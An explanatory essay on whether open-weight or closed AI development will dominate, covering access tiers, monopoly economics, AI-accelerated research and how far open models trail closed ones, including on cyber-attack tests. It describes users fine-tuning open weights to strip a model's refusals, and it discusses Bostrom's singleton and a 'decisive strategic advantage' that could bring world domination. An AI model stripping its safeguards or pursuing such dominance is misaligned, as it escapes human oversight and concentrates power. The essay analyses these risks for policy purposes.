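# Open and Closed AI Development: Whether One Path Will Dominate, and What Each Means for Safety and Power

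## What open and closed mean, and what it would be for one path to dominate

Some AI developers keep their models closed, which means they run them on their own computers and sell access. Others publish open-weight models as files that anyone can download, run and change. As of December 2026, the most capable models on the market are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. Nobody knows whether this mixture will last. One company, country or way of releasing models could come to dominate, or several could continue to coexist. The outcome affects who can misuse powerful AI, who can defend against misuse, how hard developers race each other and who ends up in control.

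### What weights are and what they allow

The leading models are neural networks, programs made of many small calculating units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the units before it, multiplies each one by a factor called a weight, adds up the results and passes a number on. An algorithm sets the weights during training, rather than a programmer writing them by hand. The network receives an example, such as a passage of text with the next word missing, and makes a guess. The algorithm then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better.

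Repeating this billions of times is expensive. Pre-training, the longest part of the process, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. After pre-training, developers refine the model on chosen examples, reward good answers, and train it to refuse dangerous requests.

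Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights. At one byte per weight, a small research model with 2.7 billion weights fills 2.7 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. A model with a trillion weights fills a terabyte and needs a server full of data-centre chips. Running a model, which researchers call inference, means feeding in a request and doing the arithmetic with the weights fixed. One run takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, so anyone who obtains the weights gets the benefit of the training for the price of the hardware to run them. Arguments about openness therefore focus more on the weights than on the program code around them.

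Most users never handle weights. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's servers run the model and return the answer. Anthropic, an American developer, charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output for its strongest public model, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page. Because every request passes through machines the developer controls, the developer can monitor use and intervene. Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and when its filters flag a question about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model often answers instead. A closed developer can also correct a fault for every customer at once. But customers depend on the developer for continued access. In 2026 they lost access to an earlier version, Claude Fable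 5, until Anthropic restored it.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images or texts in a minority language. It changes the weights for a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune through the API, on the developer's terms. Someone with the weights on their own machine needs no permission, and can use the same technique to add a specialist vocabulary or remove the model's refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose may accidentally weaken its safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

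### From internal use to full open source

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand for a range of access. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven degrees, from models that outsiders cannot access to models whose developers publish everything. Their list leaves out access for vetted users, which became important during 2026.

| Degree of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing; only the developer runs the model | The experimental OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level on Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2025, unreleased at the time |
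| Vetted access | Approved organisations use the model, with fewer restrictions | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic, US) |
| Public app or API | Anyone can pay to send requests, which the developer filters and monitors | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, US) |
| Open weights | Anyone can download, run and fine-tune the model | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI, China) |
| Full open source | Anyone can also inspect the training data and code and repeat the training | Olmicro (Ai2, US) |

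Vetted access exists because some abilities help both attackers and defenders. A model that can find a vulnerability for a program's owner to fix can also find it for an attacker. Anthropic's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access with looser filters, which security professionals can apply for. On 30 November the company extended access to Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

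The degree of access is set for each release, so the same technology can be offered with several degrees of access at once. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports that two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share one base model. The public received the version with conservative safeguards, and a small group of partners received the version without some of them. Access can also change over time. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) recounts that Anthropic at first judged a model of this class too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave access to only a handful of organisations, then released a public version less than three months later. Widening access step by step is called staged release. Moonshot widened access further and faster with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison's *Introducing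 Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model reached the company's API on 23 October, with its weights promised by 4 November, and Moonshot published them on that day.

No developer can go back from open weights to closed. A company can withdraw an API overnight, but once it has published weights, copies survive on other people's disks. Hosting sites can delete a model, which keeps it from casual users, but a determined user will find another copy. Licences give the developer only weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. Because it cannot be undone, the step from API to open weights differs in kind from the other steps, and most of the dispute is about it. A thief can also force this step if the developer's security fails, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of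 stolen weights as of December 2025.

Publishing only a model's weights does not make it open source as programmers use the term, because others can then use and change the model but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. By contrast, *Introducing Olmicro*, from the research institute Ai2, describes five models published with their training data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 snapshots from training, so that researchers can study when an ability first appears. These models have between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights, far too few to compete with frontier models, the most capable ones, for which "open" in practice means open weights.

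### Four things that could dominate

A forecast that AI will end up with "a single dominant model of development" might mean that one technical recipe, developer, release practice or world order will prevail. Evidence for one of these often has little bearing on the others.

Convergence has gone furthest in the recipe for building models. Most leading models use the transformer, a network design whose "attention" mechanism picks out which parts of the input matter for each part of the output, and their developers follow the same broad sequence of pre-training and refinement. The details vary. Olmicro, for instance, uses full attention in only a fifth of its layers and a mechanism that needs less computation in the rest. But a common recipe doesn't determine who owns a model or whether its developer releases the weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of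 R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. On a number of tests, R1 performed comparably to o1, a model of the same type that OpenAI kept closed.

A dominant developer would be a company, project or state so far ahead in AI that others could not compete with it. No developer has such a lead among released models. Even in Anthropic's own promotional comparison for Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher than Fable on a test of business workflows (53.9% against 51.4%), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes within five points of it on one of the coding tests. Outsiders cannot rule out that some company has a larger lead with an internal model, because such models rarely appear in published comparisons.

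A release practice, open or closed, would dominate if nearly all frontier models were released that way. Whether closed release already dominates depends on how many models count as frontier. In a ranking from 1 September 2026 that Mozilla reproduced, the top four models were closed and the next four were open, so closed models make up all of the top four but only half of the top eight. A practice can dominate without any single developer dominating, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell closed models and compete with one another.

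Open release does not guarantee many independent developers. Most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Many organisations could publish and run such models, but only a few had trained the originals.

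The most far-reaching possibility is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) gave this agency two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so might a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that no one could thwart. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough that a moral code would also qualify if everyone had adopted it and it enforced itself. A singleton therefore need not be a world government, and it could allow enormous diversity below the highest level.

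A dominant AI developer might become a singleton by the route Bostrom describes, using a decisive technological lead to stop everyone else from catching up. It might equally remain a very large company, still subject to taxes and the courts. A singleton could also form without a dominant developer, if states created one by agreement while dozens of firms went on building AI. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, chiefly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That trend is real, but it has never produced a singleton, and he noted that technologies such as cryptography might work against it.

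His account of the stakes still holds. A singleton could end arms races that rival powers cannot end among themselves. But the damage from a bad singleton would be harder to limit than the damage from a bad state today, because there would be no rivals to overtake it, nowhere for people to emigrate, and no better-run neighbours to show what reform could look like.

### The field in December 2026, and the two fears

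Closed American models lead. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on an index that combines many tests, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which reports these scores, puts the lag at about three months. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, supply most of the leading open weights. Their models make up the majority of the most popular on Hugging Face, according to the site's autumn survey, as reported in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). American firms also publish weights. Their strongest open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323, and Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab released large models earlier in the year. In Europe, the French company Mistral publishes weights too, and a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its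 weights, data and code.

One of the two fears behind the dispute over open and closed development is that dangerous abilities will spread to anyone who wants them. Anthropic states that people could misuse a model as capable as Fable 5.2 to mount wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and gives this as the reason for its filters. If a developer published the weights of an equally capable model, users could remove such filters and nobody could recall the copies. Özcan and colleagues concede that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models has not occurred, but consider this poor evidence of safety while abilities are growing so quickly. The case against a release depends largely on marginal risk, the danger that the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

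The other fear is that control over AI will become concentrated. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that a small group of closed providers could dominate American AI and then capture the regulators, shaping the rules to keep newcomers out. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compares this to the early web, where one company tried to control access and an open community prevented it. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic earns its money from closed access and Mozilla exists to promote the open alternative.

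The fear of dangerous abilities spreading and the fear of concentrated control conflict over the publication of weights, because publication makes users less dependent on a provider but also lets them remove its safeguards. The two fears do not always conflict, since several rival companies with closed models can limit the spread of dangerous abilities without any one of them holding all the control. Publication also does not always end dependence on a provider. If everyone uses freely downloadable models from a single supplier, they still depend on that supplier for the next generation.

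## What pushes AI toward a single leading developer, and what holds it back

A single leading developer could emerge without anyone planning it, or governments could create one by pooling their efforts in a joint project. The cost of building models might favour one large supplier, as the cost of laying pipes does for water. Or a developer might use its own AI to speed up its research until nobody could catch up. Economists know the cost problem well, and the market of 2026 is a fair test of it. A self-reinforcing lead in AI research has no real precedent, and most of the evidence about it dates from the past few months.

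### Why one supplier can be the cheapest

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all the customers at a lower total cost than two or more firms could. This usually happens when a firm must spend a great deal before it serves its first customer and little on each one after that. Water supply is an example, because a second company would have to dig up the same streets to lay its own pipes.

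Training a model is a fixed cost, like laying pipes. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run, and customers want 10 billion units of a million tokens each. A single firm spends $5 billion on training and $10 billion on running the model, an average of $1.50 per unit. If four firms split the market equally, each trains its own model and sells 2.5 billion units. Training then adds $2 to the cost of each unit, which raises each firm's average cost to $3.00. Together, the four firms spend $30 billion on a service that one firm could supply for $15 billion.

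The size of this advantage depends on how training costs compare with demand. If demand grows tenfold and training costs stay the same, average costs fall to $1.05 for one firm and $1.20 for each of four, a difference few customers would care about. If training costs also grow tenfold, the averages return to $1.50 and $3.00. Expensive training therefore pushes toward monopoly only while its cost grows as fast as demand.

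A monopolist with low costs can still charge a high price, such as $4. If four firms compete and their models are interchangeable, each gains customers by undercutting the others, until the price approaches the $1 running cost. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Customers benefit, but no firm earns back its $5 billion, so the competition lasts only as long as investors will cover the losses. They may do so because they expect their own firm to outlast the others.

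### Compute, data, talent and customers

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) applied this reasoning to AI, pointing out that one base model can correct prose, plan a holiday and find errors in code, so a firm that has paid for a model to serve one market can enter another cheaply. They then looked at what a newcomer would have to buy.

The largest expense is compute, the processing power used to train and run models. For fifteen years, leading developers had increased the compute in their frontier models about fourfold a year, and their spending on it about threefold. The compute for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and such estimates usually leave out the trial runs before the final one. Nearly all developers also depended on Nvidia for chips. Wells Fargo analysts estimated in early 2024 that it had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics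 chips.

Companies that already own a lot of data have an advantage. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook, while 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Developers can replace some of the missing text with model-generated text, but generating it takes compute, so a newcomer that does this has to spend more on chips.

Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute and strong colleagues, so newcomers have to pay extra to lure them away. But researchers who leave the leading developer take what they know to its competitors. For example, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

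A market "tips" when a modest lead attracts so many customers that rivals give up. Social networks tipped largely because each new member made the network more useful to the others. Korinek and Vipra thought this effect was much weaker for AI models, since a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when a friend joins. Developers do learn from their users' data, but that data is not the main source of a model's quality. Habit gives the leader a bigger advantage. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, which sold services based on the same GPT-4 models, took 69% of spending on generative AI. Within a year, sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, yet OpenAI still had a large lead in users and revenue.

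A company that controls an essential input, or the software through which people use AI, can shut out competitors. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while it built competing models. Google designs its own chips, rents out computing and puts its models into Gmail, and it also invested in Anthropic, a direct competitor. Ownership links like this make it harder to tell how concentrated the market is, because several frontier brands that look independent may share a few large backers.

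### The forecast against the market of 2026

In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra saw fierce competition. Four different companies held the top four places in a ranking based on users' votes, and the scores implied that users would prefer the first model to the fourth in only 57.7% of comparisons. One of the four, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached third place seventeen months after its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under twenty months. Many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs, which is close to the Bertrand case, where competition drives prices down to marginal cost. Korinek and Vipra nonetheless expected rising training costs to push the market toward concentration. They left open whether those costs or the expected profits would grow faster.

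Two years later, no single developer has taken a lasting lead. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines more than fifty tests into one score. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, the record score passed from one developer to another twelve times between March 2023 and November 2026, or about once every four months. Anthropic, which ranked fourth in the 2024 ranking, holds the current record of 174 with Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

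The cost of entry also seems to have risen more slowly than the old trend of tripling each year. At that rate, the $130 million cost of Gemini Ultra in 2023 would have grown to more than $3.5 billion in 2026, but Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system in the hundreds of millions. Better methods explain part of the difference. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 30,000 chips would finish a run of that size in about three months, and many companies and governments could afford such a run.

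In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) took the disclosure to mean that countries could no longer contain advanced AI by monitoring large computing clusters. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have needed more than 10^26 operations.

Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That fits with his other claim, because finding a better algorithm takes many trial runs. Much of the fixed cost has moved from the final training run to the research before it. A rival can sometimes copy an idea from that research for almost nothing, whereas a water company's rival has to lay its own pipes, so how far AI is a natural monopoly now depends partly on how well developers keep secrets.

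Prices are harder to interpret. In 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of text from GPT-4o, about what it was thought to cost to run. Anthropic charges $40 for Fable 5.2. Fable may cost more to run, or customers may now be willing to pay well over cost for the best model.

Software that makes it easy to switch models also works against tipping. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "router" that sends each request to the model that suits it best, guided by separate models that rate the candidates. Several of the researchers work for Martian, a company that builds such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, a market leader can't rely on habit to keep a customer whose software chooses a model afresh for every request. But routing doesn't lower the cost of training a frontier model, and a model that was best at everything would still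 receive every request.

### How a research lead could compound

Korinek and Vipra described how using AI for research can also push the industry toward monopoly, regardless of the cost per customer. A developer with better internal models can do research faster, so its next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research after that. If new improvements don't become too hard to find, the leader keeps pulling ahead.

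In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead large enough for a project to achieve complete world domination. He argued that a project's chance of getting one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the gap between the leading projects. If rivals are six months apart and the transition takes three weeks, the leader finishes before anyone else has started, whereas several projects will go through a twenty-year transition at the same time.

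A transition of weeks or months leaves little time to build chip factories, so nearly all the improvement would have to come from software. The research group Forethought studies whether this is possible. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that in many models the answer depends on a number, r, which measures how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. It is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If doubling the total research effort quadruples efficiency, r is 2.

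Once AI does all the research, better software also means more research, because the same chips can run more AI researchers or cleverer ones. In the simplest version of the model, each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. When r is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and when r is 0.5, it takes twice as long. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings (a 32-fold improvement) take about 17 months when r is 2 and more than 15 years when r is 0.5.

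Past estimates of r may be too high. Some algorithms help only in large training runs, and developers were enlarging their runs while they measured the gains, but runs would stay about the same size during a software explosion. In Davidson's made-up example, removing the effect of the extra compute reduces a year's apparent gain from 3.3 times to 2.5 times. He expects the real bias to be small, since companies probably compare models only a few months apart. But the correction in his example cuts the growth rate by about a quarter, which would lower an estimate of r from 1.2 to 0.9. Estimates this close to the threshold can't support a confident forecast either way.

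### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Until 2026, outsiders had little evidence beyond anecdotes of how much AI contributes to AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* set out a way to track how much of this work the company's models do. According to Globaia, Anthropic divided model development into 378 kinds of task and rated each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). Claude "leads" a task if it takes a high-level request and does most of the work, and a person then approves the result. Claude led 1% of the work in March 2026 and 26% in August, and none of the work was fully automated.

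Anthropic used Claude to produce the ratings. They exactly matched those of its staff 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task. A bigger limitation is that a share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. According to a survey by Epoch AI, AI typically leads in writing and reviewing code, while people still choose what to work on and how to divide up the compute. If those decisions take up most of the time, handing the coding to AI will not make the next model arrive much sooner.

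*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A small team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic's models had been improving by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, they have improved by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

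The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The 1.4 figure is especially relevant to dominance because, if Anthropic was behind in 2025, some of its rapid progress was catching up, and the frontier as a whole moved more slowly than Anthropic did. METR also considered that other companies may have tuned their earlier models to these tests, which would make 1.4 too low. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right.

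### Limited compute

The first reply to the compounding argument is that AI can multiply researchers but not the chips they experiment on. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how much this limit slows compounding. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If each supplies half the growth and only the algorithms speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms supply two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of labour, and tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for some uncertainty, she estimates that doubling the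 overall pace takes four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough guess for today to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

On these figures, researchers who work ten times as fast produce only twice the progress, but progress is still accelerating. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors.) Scarce compute also does little to protect a weaker rival, because if experiments limit research, the developer with the most chips to run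 them has the advantage.

### Leaks of ideas

A leader can only pull away if others don't learn its methods. The clearest recent example of others catching up is in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025, and by the end of March Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on the index, so OpenAI's lead lasted about six months.

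Public research also supplies a good deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer recipes cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3.7, and newer data cut it by a factor of 12. Both gains were freely available to anyone. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, ten million times fewer than 10^26, and the methods that matter most at the frontier may never have been made public. If data matters as much at the frontier as it did in these experiments, leaks will also help less, because an employee who changes jobs can remember a technique but not a carefully filtered dataset.

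Competition has made developers more secretive. Korinek and Vipra note that most of them published their model designs fairly freely before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's report as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals can still learn from the leader through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) or theft. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose analysis Globaia summarises, thinks China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that matches the best human researchers, and catch up within a few months.

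### Rivals that accelerate too

OpenAI, like Anthropic, is speeding up. In November 2026 it published the loss of thirteen of its models, measured after pre-training, on a fixed sample of text from its own code. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

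The steeper line doesn't prove that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. It covers less than a year, and Kaplan points out that loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in the later stage of training, when developers teach it to solve science problems and write code. But the line does suggest that whatever is speeding up Anthropic isn't unique to Anthropic.

Whether this keeps rivals level depends on when they speed up. If the leader is four months ahead and both companies improve by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, the leader is ahead by a third of a year's progress, or 4.7 points. If progress then triples to 42 points a year and the rival still reaches every level four months after the leader, the gap grows to 14 points, as much as each company used to gain in a year.

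| Change of pace | Leader's advantage a year later | Lag a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 4.7 points | 4 months |
| The leader triples its pace and the rival does so four months later | 14 points | 4 months |
| Both triple their pace on the same day | 4.7 points | 1.3 months |
| Only the leader triples its pace | 32.7 points | 9.3 months |

The second row fits naturally if companies speed up because their own models have become good enough to help with research. A rival then gets the same boost only when its models reach the same level. The third row fits better if the boost comes from something everyone can buy or copy at once. For example, a leader that sells its best model through an API gives competitors a research assistant as good as its own. Korinek and Vipra suggested for this reason that outsiders should get prompt access to the leading companies' most capable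 tools.

Estimates of how much the pace will rise differ widely. Globaia sets out two readings of METR's result. If AI has given research a one-off boost, 2027 will bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate, and a four-month lag will be worth roughly 9 points. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model puts 2027's progress at four to five years' worth, and the same lag will be worth about 19 to 23 points. METR's data can't yet show which reading is right. An index score doesn't measure power, and nobody knows how many points would amount to a decisive advantage.

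A large multiplier can only widen a lead that already exists, and the top two released models are almost level. Both developers also have stronger unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November, and that the latest scores well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI's data also includes an unreleased November model. The published curves don't show which developer is ahead, so a gap could open between the two companies for some months before it appeared in any public ranking.

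## How far open-weight models trail closed ones, and how they catch up

Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by about two to ten months, according to estimates from 2025 and 2026. The estimates vary with what a test measures, who runs it and how they calculate the gap.

### How researchers measure a lag

Researchers measure an open-weight model's lag by finding when a closed model first reached its score. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached the same level on 20 January 2025, so R1 was 130 days behind. Raschka made this comparison for several large open-weight releases, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale.

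| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. If the next open-weight leader arrives 90 days after Kimi and is also 64 days behind, the lag will climb from 64 to 154 days before it drops back, averaging 109. An estimate made on release days will therefore be lower than an average over all days, even if both use the same scores.

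These figures also only give the age of the closed models that open ones match today. Open models may take more or less time than that to match today's closed ones.

### Estimates on general tests

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. Epoch compared models on its Capabilities Index and treated two as equal if the difference between their scores could be noise. DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, therefore counted as matching GPT-4, which scored 126, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. The gap varied widely over the period. It closed completely in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1 405B scored level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reopened when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

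In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated the lag again with a different method and got four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the closed frontier was not clearly better. Epoch redrew its test results at random many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed frontier in at least 5% of these reruns. That threshold is lenient towards open models, and the lag would have been six months if Epoch had required a higher score outright. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap widened, since the method changed and the first estimate's interval already included four.

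A third study, *How far behind are open models* (Ihle et al., 2026), measured the lag on individual tests instead of an index, using about 110 comparisons across 17 benchmarks. For most benchmarks, it set a threshold at every 5% of the possible score and measured the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

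Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the decisions about whether a missing model would have crossed a threshold first, and the researchers overruled some. Results from different testers are also hard to combine. A reader pointed out that Opus 4.6 scored 63% on a reasoning test when a US government team ran it and about 69% when the test's makers did, a difference larger than the usual 5% step.

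Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete half the time. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need. It doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open model can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also found that task length doubles faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

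Extrapolations of the gap between open and closed models have a poor record. In *Prediction*, a post for the software company Doubleword, Dborin extended the trend of a shrinking gap and projected that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier.

People who want to run a model at home wait longer for frontier performance. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in August 2025 the open-weight models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier.

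### The lag in cyber skills

Since 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well models can attack computer systems. Its July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen of the tasks suited people with a technical background and little security experience, and eight needed a specialist with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

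The institute also built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cyber skills. AISI gave the network results less weight than the short-task results because it had only a few such networks and couldn't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

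The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A user who needs only last year's level of capability can therefore buy about 70 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run.

From these results, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It warned against assuming the gap would keep shrinking, because in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps it had seen, and no open model had yet matched them.

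Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October that, by Epoch AI's figures, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the gap between closed models and "today's" best open model. If Epoch counted back from October, about two of those months passed after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, so the lag at release was about four to five months, well within AISI's range.

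In the newest result, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model performed about as well as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on three new networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42.

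### Why the estimates differ

Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind closed models on a general index and about five months behind on simulated attacks. Some of that difference is probably real, because a developer can be better at some things than others, and the rest comes from the tests themselves.

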